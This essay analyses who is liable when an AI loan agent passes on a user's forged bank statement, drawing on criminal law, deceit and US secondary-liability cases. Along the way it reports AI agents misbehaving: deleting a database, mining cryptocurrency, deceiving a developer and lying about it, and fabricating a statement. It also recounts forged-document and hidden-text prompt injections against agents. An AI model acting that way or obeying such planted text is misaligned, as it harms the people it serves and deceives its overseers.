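# Who is liable when a user feeds an AI agent forged documents: knowledge, wilful blindness and the duty to check

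## What happens when a user gives an AI agent forged documents

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account, with little human help along the way. People can use agents to submit paperwork to others, such as insurance claims, rental applications and requests for credit. If a user supplies a forged document, the agent may pass it on, and whoever relies on it may lose money. The forger has clearly done wrong. It is harder to decide whether the business that ran the agent shares the blame or owes the victim anything, and what it must have known for either to be true.

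For example, a borrower who lacks the savings to qualify for a loan alters a bank statement and uploads it to a loan-application agent. The agent copies the balance into the form, attaches the statement and submits the application. Nobody at the business that runs the agent looks at the statement. The lender pays out and loses $40,000 when the borrower defaults.

The case is hypothetical, but most of its parts exist. *AI-mortgage broker Ralo opens, raises $2.9M of capital* (Finkelstein, 2026) describes a broker that automates the whole process without the commissioned loan officers, processors and underwriters who would once have handled the statement. Lenders use agents too. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the bank TD uses one to gather missing documents and verify data on mortgage applications, so a forged statement could pass through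 two pieces of software before a person sees it. Mortgage attorney Peter Idziak told Sexton (2026), in *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns*, that altering a bank statement used to take a graphic designer but a chatbot can now do it. Idziak had not yet heard of borrowers using their own agents to shop for loans, so borrowers' use of agents may still lag behind the technology.

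The *user* is the person who instructs the agent, in this case the borrower, who also supplies the forged input. The *deployer* is the business that runs the loan agent and offers it to borrowers. The *developer* is the company that trained the agent's model, and the *third party* is the lender, who relied on what the agent submitted. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists more roles, including the suppliers of the agent's tools and of the platform it runs on. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a developer that sold its own loan agent to the public would also be the deployer.

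In agency law, which governs people who act for others, the user is the agent's "principal". Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, take their definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the common law. Under that definition, one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Much of agency law determines when a third party can hold the principal to what the agent did.

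The borrower fits the role of principal fairly well, since she set the goal and the software pursued it for her. The software fits the role of agent badly because it cannot consent to anything, and Desai and Riedl treat AI agents as tools. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that a two-party relationship describes an AI agent poorly, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what it does. That objection has some force here, since the borrower chose the goal but the deployer decided whether the agent would compare the statement with anything else before filing it.

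If a human clerk at a brokerage had knowingly sent in the forged statement, the brokerage might have had to pay for the clerk's wrong under the rule of vicarious liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, thinks this rule does not apply to software. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the panel reasons that an AI has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable, so there is no liability for anyone else to take on. The panel's statement does not bind the courts, and it leaves room for special duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Outside those duties, on the panel's view, a claim against the deployer in English law has to rest on something that the deployer, or a person working for it, did or failed to do.

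### Two cases that look similar

An outsider may plant false material where a user's agent will find it. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a London security institute, imagines a small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The user here is honest and is the victim. It is an open question whether British payment rules, which refer to deceiving a consumer, cover a payment made by deceived software. In the loan example, the user is the deceiver and a stranger bears the loss. This difference matters for any system of checks because the borrower, unlike the business, wants the checks to fail.

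An agent may also do harm that nobody asked for. IMDA cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards, and another agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Semafor reported in August 2026 on tests of hacking ability in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to urge a human developer to add the code to a project, and then told people it was an innocent mistake. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses such behaviour as a "responsibility gap", because the user did not ask for the harm, the developer could not predict it, and the software cannot be guilty of anything.

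The loan example has no such gap, because the user is guilty and the agent did what she told it to do. The open question is whether anyone else is responsible with her.

A single file can contain both the borrower's forgery and the agent's own misbehaviour, though. Suppose the forged statement covered two months, the lender required three, and the agent made up the third. A court might have to treat the month the agent invented differently from the two the borrower forged.

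### Agents that accepted false documents

The best-documented episode involves Claudius, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let the newspaper's reporters test it in November 2025. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs built the set-up. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the workplace chat. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), republished by the newspaper To Vima, describes what happened.

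The first version of the agent, Claudius, gave in to persuasion alone. One journalist told it that it was breaking a plainly fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero, and the business was soon more than $1,000 in the red, before anyone had used a forged document. Anthropic then installed a newer model and added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", to act as chief executive and supervise Claudius. For a while this worked, and Claudius turned down requests for lower prices.

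The reporter Katherine Long then produced a PDF purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also wrote false minutes of a board meeting, naming people in the chat as directors, in which the board suspended Seymour's approval powers and halted all for-profit vending. Claudius told Seymour. After some discussion Seymour accepted it, and everything was free again.

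As in the loan example, a person with an interest in the outcome supplied a false document, and the agent acted on it without establishing where it came from. Here, though, the loss fell on the people running the experiment, who had invited the attack, and no outsider relied on anything. Anthropic also told the newspaper that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones its ordinary users get, and suggested that the long message history may have made the agent lose track of its goals. Both models are now more than a year old. The test therefore shows that an agent can accept forged papers, but gives little indication of how often a current one would.

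Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's own account of the wider experiment, reports that Anthropic had put in no new defences against such tricks. The supervising agent shared many of Claudius's blind spots because the same underlying model ran both. A deployer that used a second copy of its loan agent to check the first might have the same problem. Claudius also believed a staff member in Anthropic's own office who claimed, without a document or any other evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the chief executive agent. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of these failures. Claudius's quotes became more realistic once its instructions required it to double-check prices and delivery times with its research tools.

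As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly reported prosecution in which forged papers reached the victim through an AI agent, though a case in a local court could easily have gone unnoticed. The existing criminal cases concern AI as the forger's tool. In November 2026, ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reported charges over an alleged theft of about $129 million in which AI was used to fool people. An Indian case, reported in Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools*, is closer to the loan example. Police say that two brothers altered other people's identity papers with AI editing apps and took out more than 70 loans, worth over 10 million rupees, from online lenders that required no physical verification. The report doesn't mention the brothers or the lenders using an AI agent.

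A US executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or who use agents to take data unlawfully for later crimes. These priorities don't cover a borrower who uploads a false statement to a loan agent.

### States of mind and standards of proof

No court has decided such a case, so the argument relies on older distinctions about what a person knew or wanted. These rank states of mind from the most blameworthy to the blameless. A company has no mind of its own, so the examples here concern its managers. Whether anything the agent registered can count as the company's knowledge is a separate dispute.

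| State of mind | Meaning | The deployer in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Wanting the wrongful result | Managers built the agent to get forged statements past lenders. |
| Knowledge | Awareness that a particular fact is true | A manager knows that this statement is forged and lets the agent file it. |
| Wilful blindness | Strong suspicion, with deliberate avoidance of confirmation | A manager strongly suspects this statement and refuses to open the report that would settle the matter. |
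| Recklessness | Awareness of a risk, taken without justification | Managers know that some borrowers upload forgeries and, to save money, let the agent file everything unchecked. |
| Negligence | Failure to take reasonable care, with or without awareness of the risk | Nobody thought about forgery, and a careful loan business would have. |
| No fault | Reasonable care throughout | The deployer ran sensible checks and the forgery passed them. |

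Liability depends largely on whether the deployer knew that a particular document was forged or only that forgery happens. Few businesses in the mortgage trade could now plead ignorance of the general risk, which the trade press covers. Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) reports a survey in which 18 per cent of Australian borrowers said they had used AI to create or alter loan documents. Despite the headline, the survey did not separate honest uses from false ones. A deployer that knows of the general risk and files a borrower's statement unchecked, without good reason, could be reckless, but its general awareness does not amount to knowing that the statement was false.

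The same $40,000 loss can lead to a criminal case, a civil case or both. Criminal courts punish offenders, and serious fraud offences generally require a highly culpable state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. In civil courts, which mostly order one party to pay another, negligence can be enough. Under strict liability, which does not depend on fault or knowledge, even a careful deployer can be liable.

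The standards of proof also differ. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A civil claimant normally has to prove that the case is more likely true than not (the balance of probabilities), although many American states require stronger evidence for a claim of fraud. Suppose the deployer's emails make it 70 per cent likely that a manager knew about the forged statement. Courts do not really work in percentages, but at that likelihood the lender would ordinarily prove knowledge in a civil claim, while a prosecutor would fail to prove it.

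The borrower could be liable on both counts, but is unlikely to have $40,000 after defaulting on a loan, so the lender has a reason to pursue the deployer. If the lender and the deployer have a contract, its terms may settle who bears the loss. Without one, the lender usually cannot rely on the deployer's agreement with the borrower because, as IMDA explains, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The lender would then probably sue in negligence, and would have to show that the deployer owed it a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a loss that was not too remote. The Taskforce expects contributory negligence, a partial defence that reduces damages where the claimant was also careless, to apply to AI cases as it does elsewhere. A lender that never checked the statement itself might therefore recover less than the full sum.

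### Five views of the deployer's position

The views run from the most lenient towards the deployer to the most demanding.

1. Only the borrower is culpable, because she alone lied and the agent was merely her instrument.
2. The deployer shares her guilt only if it intended the fraud, as it would if it had built the agent to get false papers past lenders.
3. The deployer answers for a forgery that it knew about, or that it suspected and chose not to confirm.
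4. The deployer answers for a forgery that reasonable checks would have caught, even if nobody there suspected anything.
5. The deployer pays the lender's $40,000 whatever it knew and however careful it was, as a cost of running the agent.

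## The view that only the user who lied is culpable

The most lenient of the five views blames only the borrower, as if she had filled in the form herself. Much of the support for this view comes from an old criminal-law doctrine about people who commit crimes through someone else.

### Innocent agents in criminal law

Most serious offences require both a prohibited act and a guilty mind, but one person can do the act while another has the guilty mind. Suppose a smuggler hides drugs in a suitcase and asks an unsuspecting friend to carry it through customs. A court can convict the smuggler of importing drugs if he had the state of mind that the offence requires, his friend lacked it, and he caused his friend to do the prohibited act. The law then treats the friend's act as the smuggler's own, and the friend is an "innocent agent" who has committed no crime. Children below the age of criminal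 responsibility and people with a defence of insanity can also be innocent agents.

An early example is *Saunders and Archer*, an English case from the 1570s. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, meaning to kill her, and she passed it to their daughter, who ate it and died. According to the case summary *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, Saunders was guilty of the girl's murder, and his wife, who did not know about the poison, was innocent. The case doesn't fit the doctrine exactly, because Saunders never asked his wife to feed the child and did not want the child dead, so the judges also had to transfer his intention from one victim to the other. That extra step could matter with an AI agent, which may choose its own route to a goal. A borrower who expected her forged statement to go to one bank would have a weak defence if she argued that the agent had sent it to another.

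*Cogan and Leak* (1975) is nearer to the modern doctrine. Leak persuaded Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife. Leak knew that she did not consent, but Cogan said he believed that she did. A jury convicted both men of rape. The Court of Appeal then cleared Cogan, because the House of Lords had ruled a few weeks earlier that an honest belief in consent was a defence even if it was unreasonable. (Parliament has since changed that rule.) The court upheld Leak's conviction and, in a passage that *Regina v Cogan and Another* quotes, described him as using Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose". The case is useful because the court had to decide what happens to the instigator when the other man is cleared. Krook obscures this by wrongly stating that Cogan was never charged.

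Leak was convicted of aiding and abetting, which doesn't describe his role well. A helper is normally guilty only if somebody else committed the crime, and the court had held that Cogan hadn't. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer, argued in *Innocent Agency and Causation* (1992) that the instigator in such a case is the perpetrator, rather than an accessory to something that was no crime.

The same distinction matters for AI agents. If a user orders an AI to commit a crime, it seems safer to say that she committed it herself, whether directly or through an innocent agent, than to hold her liable as an accessory or for conspiracy, as Krook suggests. Software cannot commit a crime, so a user who was merely an accessory would be helping with an offence that nobody had committed. Conspiracy takes two people, so that charge would also fail if she acted alone.

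### The doctrine in statute

Several legal systems have put the doctrine into legislation. Section 2(b) of Title 18 of the US Code punishes as a principal anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal offence if that person or another performed it directly. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, a template from which many American states have borrowed, similarly makes people answerable for the conduct of an "innocent or irresponsible person" whom they cause to act, if they have the culpability the offence requires. Section 25 of the German Criminal Code treats as a perpetrator anyone who commits an offence personally or through another.

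Australia's federal Criminal Code is more explicit. The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency* explains that the defendant must have the required fault for every physical element of the offence, and must procure conduct by another person that would have been an offence if the defendant had done it. In the Department's example, which resembles a loan application, a fraudster posts a false order for goods and sends an unwitting person to collect them. Neither does everything required for the offence of obtaining by deception, but the fraudster is guilty because the law counts the collector's act together with the fraudster's lie.

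The Australian wording also departs from *Cogan and Leak*. In 1975 a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, so Leak would not have committed that offence if he had done the act himself. The borrower has no such immunity, since a forged application is fraud whether she files it herself or has someone else file it.

The Australian, German and Model Penal Code provisions are more awkward to apply because they all require the defendant to have acted through another *person*. The American federal provision refers only to causing an act, so a federal prosecutor might not have to establish whether the loan agent counts as a person.

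### Tool or innocent person

A court could treat the loan agent as a tool, like a fax machine. The borrower then made the false statement herself, and the court needs no special doctrine. Alternatively, it could treat the loan agent as an innocent agent, like the friend with the suitcase. But criminal courts are wary of stretching offences by analogy, so a rule about "another person" may not cover software. The innocent agent could instead be the deployer, a company that the law counts as a person. It ran the program that filed the application and didn't know the statement was false. If one of the company's clerks had submitted the application in good faith, the clerk would fit the old doctrine exactly.

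In the plain case, it makes no difference which of these the court chooses. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, for example, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The borrower satisfies each part, at least if a human lender reads the statement (lies that only software reads raise a separate question). *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide by American practitioners to criminal liability for generative AI, likewise concludes that AI's help leaves the analysis of a user's own liability essentially unchanged, much as a human accomplice's help would.

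Whether the agent counts as a tool or as something more like a person starts to matter when it does something the user never asked for. Suppose a lender wants three months of statements, the borrower uploads two genuine ones, and the agent makes up the third. If the agent is a tool, the borrower has submitted a false document and her defence is that she didn't know. If the agent is more like a person, a court would first ask whether she caused the forgery, since she only asked the agent to file the application. Either way, she is not guilty of an offence that requires knowledge. But under a rule that penalised false filings regardless of knowledge, only treating the agent like a person would help her.

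Suppose that she did forge the first two months, and told the agent to get her approved whatever it took. She is guilty of fraud over those months. As for the third, which the agent invented, Krook suggests that a user is generally responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if she foresaw it as a possible outcome, and cites *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1985 decision of the Privy Council. But the UK Supreme Court rejected that approach in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intention. To hold the borrower liable as the instigator of the invented month, a prosecutor would therefore have to show that she intended the agent to produce false evidence if it needed to. Her instruction and her own forgeries would be good evidence of that.

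The agent might also detect the forgery. A human helper who spotted the wrong typeface on the statement and carried on would no longer be innocent, and could be guilty alongside the borrower, but a program that detects it and files the statement anyway isn't guilty of anything. This doesn't help the borrower. In Australia, as the Attorney-General's Department explains, the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the "innocent" agent was innocent. The deployer may face a greater risk of liability, because its own system had detected a warning sign.

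### Krook's twenty outcomes

Krook works through five scenarios in which an AI agent plays a part in a crime. In each, the agent hires a human "tasker" through an online labour platform to do physical work. The table shows who, on Krook's analysis, would be liable under existing criminal law.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Human tasker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
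| The user deliberately prompts a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents instruct one another | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts one of the twenty outcomes as clear liability, ten as dependent on a mental state such as knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine as no liability. These totals add up if the two "unlikely" entries count as conditional and the "very unlikely" one as no liability. The only clear case is the user who deliberately prompts a crime, and the borrower with her forged statement falls into that category.

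Krook's count gives the lenient view less support than it may seem to. Five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the agent itself, which could never have been liable. More importantly for the loan example, Krook considers the company that built the agent but not the deployer, a separate business that runs it for customers. The analysis shows that a deliberate user is the easiest person to convict, which few people would dispute, but it cannot show that nobody else is culpable.

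The argument over deployers might follow Krook's reasoning about developers. A developer that foresaw its product committing a crime and built no safeguards could be negligent. But common-law courts are reluctant to punish people for failing to act. The exceptions concern people with the power to control the offender, such as a passenger who could have stopped a dangerous driver, and Krook points out that a developer is not there to intervene while a user is typing. The deployer of a loan agent is closer to the passenger's position because its system handles every file.

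### Civil claims for deceit

The lender may care more about recovering $40,000 than about a conviction. Its most natural claim against the borrower is for deceit, the civil wrong of making a false statement, knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true, and intending someone to act on it. As in criminal law, the person who knows the truth and the person who makes the statement may be different people. Three English cases deal with that situation.

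In *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840), a letting agent assured a prospective tenant that there was nothing objectionable about a house. The owner knew that there was a brothel next door, but the agent didn't. When the tenant learned of the brothel and backed out, the owner sued him. The tenant's defence of fraud failed because the agent had believed what he said and the owner had not arranged for him to say it.

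In *Ludgater v Love* (1881), a farmer who knew his sheep were diseased hid this from his son and sent him to sell them, intending him to describe them as sound. The son believed they were sound and said so. The Court of Appeal held the father liable for deceit.

In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent recommended a bungalow to a buyer in terms that turned out to be untrue. The owner knew that the bungalow had a history of subsidence, but the estate agent did not. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim of fraud because neither man had been dishonest, and it would not combine the owner's knowledge with the estate agent's statements to find dishonesty.

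The borrower is in the farmer's position. She uploaded the false statement so that the agent would pass it on, and the lender could sue her for deceit even if she never contacted the lender herself. She would be closer to the owners in *Cornfoot* and *Armstrong* if she had uploaded only genuine papers and the agent, finding an empty box on the form, had falsely told the lender that she had no other debts, without her intending or expecting it to. She might still have to pay damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967. Under the Act, someone who enters a contract because of the other side's false statement can claim damages unless the other side had reasonable grounds to believe it.

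The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applies similar reasoning to false statements by AI chatbots. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that deceit can arise only if the developer or user intended the AI to produce the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and intended someone to believe it. The developer or user need not have read the particular sentence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that sufficient involvement in setting the parameters or objectives of what the AI communicated can be enough. The borrower was sufficiently involved, having chosen both the document and the goal.

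An unsuspecting deployer had no such intention. According to Slaughter and May's account of the statement, someone who passes on AI output as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. But a deployer that told lenders it had confirmed each applicant's savings would be making a statement of its own, and would be liable for deceit if it knew it hadn't confirmed them or didn't care whether it had.

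### The case for stopping at the user

The borrower deceived the company that deployed the agent before she deceived the lender. Proponents of this view argue that if the law treats an unwitting courier as innocent, it should treat an unwitting company the same way.

Developers have taken a similar position in the rules they write for their models. In guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic has written that a person who supplies false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for any harm that results. It asks the model to act on a sensible reading of the information it has, even though that information may later prove false. In the first version of its Model Spec (2024), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI gave the example of a user who claims to own a shop and asks how shoplifters usually operate. OpenAI thought the model should help, and that a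 user who misused the answer would be responsible for the misuse. These rules do not bind a court, and the companies that wrote them have an interest in where blame falls. The rules also mostly concern information that a user goes on to misuse, whereas a loan agent itself puts the forged statement in front of the victim. Anthropic's wording, "at least part", also leaves room for others to share the responsibility.

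A stronger argument comes from causation. English law generally treats a free, deliberate and informed act by an adult as breaking the chain of causation between an earlier person's conduct and the harm. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), one man prepared a syringe of heroin for another, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the dead man had freely chosen to inject himself. The borrower chose to commit fraud just as freely, but the agent's decision to file the statement was not informed in the same sense. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI with a child, whose acts usually don't break the chain even when they are deliberate. So the borrower cannot avoid liability by blaming the agent, but the deployer can apparently argue that the borrower's fraud broke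 the chain.

The Taskforce's final statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues and published in July 2026, covers civil liability for people who did not set out to cause harm. The Taskforce compares AI developers and deployers to knife manufacturers. A knife manufacturer presumably knows that some customers will hurt people, but generally isn't liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. A developer or deployer of AI is likewise unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses it.

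Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports two exceptions. The developer or deployer may be liable if it had the power to prevent the misuse and failed to use that power when it should have, or if the AI was "obviously dangerous". The Taskforce adds that the more general-purpose the AI is, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be.

The comparison fits the developer of the underlying model fairly well, because people use the model for many purposes and the developer may never learn that one of them was a mortgage application. It fits the deployer of a loan agent less well. The agent does one job, and submitting a false bank statement is among the most predictable ways to abuse it.

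The order of events also differs, because a knife manufacturer finishes its work before the crime begins, whereas the deployer's system receives the statement after the borrower has forged it and sends it on before the lender is harmed. The borrower's choice to forge the statement may well interrupt a chain that began when the deployer released the agent, but it is much harder to see how it could interrupt the system's later filing of the statement without checking it. The exception for people who could have prevented the misuse closely fits this situation. The dispute is then about whether the deployer should have checked the statement, and the idea of a free criminal choice does not resolve that.

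A&O Shearman doubts the knife analogy for a different reason, which is that misuse of an AI model could have far more serious and widespread consequences. It also notes that English courts have been willing to hear claims against someone who created a "source of danger". In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a shipbroker had assumed a duty of care by selling a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably go to Bangladeshi yards with dangerous working practices. The Taskforce considers it "not impossible" that an AI developer could be liable on this basis, but expects such cases to be rare. The point about severity has little force in the loan example, where the loss is $40,000, but it would have more if one agent were filing thousands of applications a week.

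None of this covers the month of figures that the agent made up. The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A file with two months of forged figures and one month of figures invented by the agent therefore falls under both of the Taskforce's principles, and a court might have to decide which pages led the lender to pay.

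### Users who cannot be found or cannot pay

One objection is that if only the user is liable, often nobody pays. The borrower probably cannot repay the lender, and other users may be impossible to trace. Krook mentions people who hide behind a VPN or a shell company, or who run an open-source model that requires no account.

Defenders of the view can reply that guilt does not depend on how easy someone is to find. A company does not become guilty because the user can't be found, just as a locksmith does not become guilty of a burglary because the police can't find the burglar. Krook's table lists the unidentified user as not liable, but that describes a failure of enforcement, since the person who typed the instruction did the same wrong whether or not anyone identifies them.

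The objection is also weaker for loans than for many other frauds. A lender normally knows the borrower's name and address, and a mortgage lender can usually sell the house. Lenders can also check the statement themselves, refuse the loan or charge more for the risk. English law leaves some losses with the victim. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce as saying that, in the absence of fault, the risk of harm "lies where it falls".

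This reply is more convincing about blame than about compensation. A lender that has lost $40,000 can recover little from a culpable borrower who is bankrupt. The threat of damages will hardly deter a borrower with no assets, although the threat of prison might. Borrowers can also use false names. The brothers arrested in Gurugram allegedly borrowed with other people's identity papers, so a lender that pursued the people named on the loans would be pursuing other victims. Krook worries that nothing deters crimes for which no one is liable, and so proposes strict liability for some of them.

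A defender of the view could accept a more modest duty to keep the user traceable. Krook notes that prompts and chat logs can serve as evidence, and that an American court has ordered a company to preserve them. Krook also discusses proposals to tie every agent's actions to a human with a unique identifier. A deployer that verified its customers' identities and kept its logs could give the lender a name, the uploaded file and the time of the upload, without having to pay for the loan. The view is hardest to defend for a deployer that let people file applications anonymously and deleted the records, because its own choices would have prevented the lender from tracing the one culpable person.

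## The view that a deployer must intend the fraud

The second view holds a deployer liable only if it wanted people to use its agent for fraud; knowing that some of them would is not enough. This covers a company that built its loan agent to slip forged statements past lenders, since that company could hardly claim that the borrower had fooled it too, but it covers few other deployers.

Lawyers call this *secondary liability*, meaning liability for helping or encouraging another person's wrong. The usual example is a getaway driver, who takes nothing from the bank but intentionally helps the robbers. If it were enough to help and to know that some customers commit crimes, phone companies and hardware shops, like the knife manufacturers in the Taskforce's comparison, would be liable for many crimes in which they had no real part. Courts therefore require more, and much of the American argument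 about what else to require has taken place in copyright law.

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, begins with a 1911 case in which the Supreme Court held the producer of a silent film of *Ben-Hur* liable for unauthorised screenings in theatres, because it had advertised the film for that use. In 1984 the Court held that Sony, which made home video recorders, was not liable, because people could use the recorders lawfully, for instance to watch a broadcast later. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster and StreamCast, two makers of file-sharing software that had tried to attract former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that had shut down after losing in court.

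### Cox v. Sony

In 2013 and 2014 Sony Music and other record companies sent more than 163,000 notices to Cox Communications, an American internet provider. The notices listed internet addresses that the companies alleged were being used to share music illegally. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy that began with requests to the subscriber and ended with cutting off service. Over the two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

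A jury ordered Cox to pay a little under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, $1 billion in total. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement. The court thought the evidence showed that Cox knew of specific repeat infringers, expected them to continue infringing, and kept them as customers to avoid losing revenue.

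The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, and Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them. He held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, by encouraging it through specific acts, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement, though only weakly, and internet access has many lawful uses.

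Most of this was familiar, but the word "only" was new. For decades, federal appeals courts had also accepted a third route to liability, in which the provider knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa complains that the majority closed this route with almost no analysis and applied a rule about products to a service. Sony had no further dealings with the people who bought its video recorders and could not tell which of them would copy illegally. Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could learn about them, and the same is true of a company that runs a loan agent.

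Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, reached the same result for a different reason. She thought the Court's precedents left room for ordinary aiding and abetting, and that a court can sometimes infer intent when someone goes ahead knowing that harm is substantially certain to follow. But in her view Cox didn't know enough, because a notice identified only a connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Other connections served universities, hospitals and military bases.

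Sotomayor also warned that the majority "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because a provider that faces no realistic prospect of liability has no reason to qualify for protection from it. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions. American copyright law offers one to internet companies that, among other things, adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Cox had lost this protection in an earlier case because it had not implemented its policy properly.

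Thomas answered that the safe harbour only creates extra defences and that, under the statute, a failure to qualify must not count against a provider. That reading is fair, but it doesn't address her point about incentives. Her warning seems right for companies like Cox that only provide access. Ochoa expects companies that host users' files to keep meeting the safe harbour's conditions, because they can still be liable in other ways that require neither knowledge nor intent.

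### How close the help must be to the wrong

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American statute that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms, had recommended its content to users, and had done too little to remove it.

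The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the claim. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court held that the companies could be liable only if they had helped with the attack itself, not just ISIS in general. *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies to Social Media Companies* (Parr, 2024) points out that the family had not alleged that the attacker used social media. Parr also describes the Court's sliding scale. If the help was slight or remote, the claimant needs strong evidence that the defendant knew what it was helping with, but if the help was direct and extraordinary, a court can more readily infer that the defendant took part knowingly.

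The loan agent helped very directly, by filing the statement that led the lender to pay, so a lender could argue that fairly weak evidence of knowledge should be enough. But the deployer gave this borrower the same help as everyone else, and the Court counted it in the social media companies' favour that they had treated ISIS like any other user. Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that a bank might fare worse than a platform because banks know more about their customers. A deployer that holds borrowers' payslips and bank statements seems closer to a bank than to a platform.

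In 2025 the Court applied similar reasoning when Mexico sued gun manufacturers for supplying dealers that sold to drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints much of Justice Kagan's opinion. She wrote that an ordinary merchant is not liable for customers' crimes merely because it knows that some customers will misuse its goods. To be liable, it must promote the crime in some way and make it its own.

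Her contrasting example was *Direct Sales* (1943), about a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this one 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction, relying on the warning together with the discounts and the sales pressure.

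### Knowing in time to stop

In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when a criminal accomplice's knowledge counts as intent. The buyers in a marijuana sale ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers fired at them. Witnesses disagreed about whether the shooter was Rosemond or another seller, so prosecutors argued that even if Rosemond hadn't fired, he had aided and abetted the use of a gun in a drug crime. The Court held that an aider and abettor must do something to further the crime and must intend to facilitate all of it, in this case an armed sale and not just a sale. Someone who actively takes part in a crime while knowing what it involves counts as intending it, even if he would have preferred his partner to be unarmed. However, he must have that knowledge while he still has a realistic chance to withdraw.

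If a loan company's agent files a forged statement on Monday and a manager learns of the forgery only on Tuesday, the manager has not aided the fraud by filing it. If the manager learns on Sunday and lets the filing go ahead, a prosecutor could argue that this knowledge amounts to intent. On the reasoning in *Rosemond*, wishing that the borrower had been honest wouldn't be a defence for an active participant.

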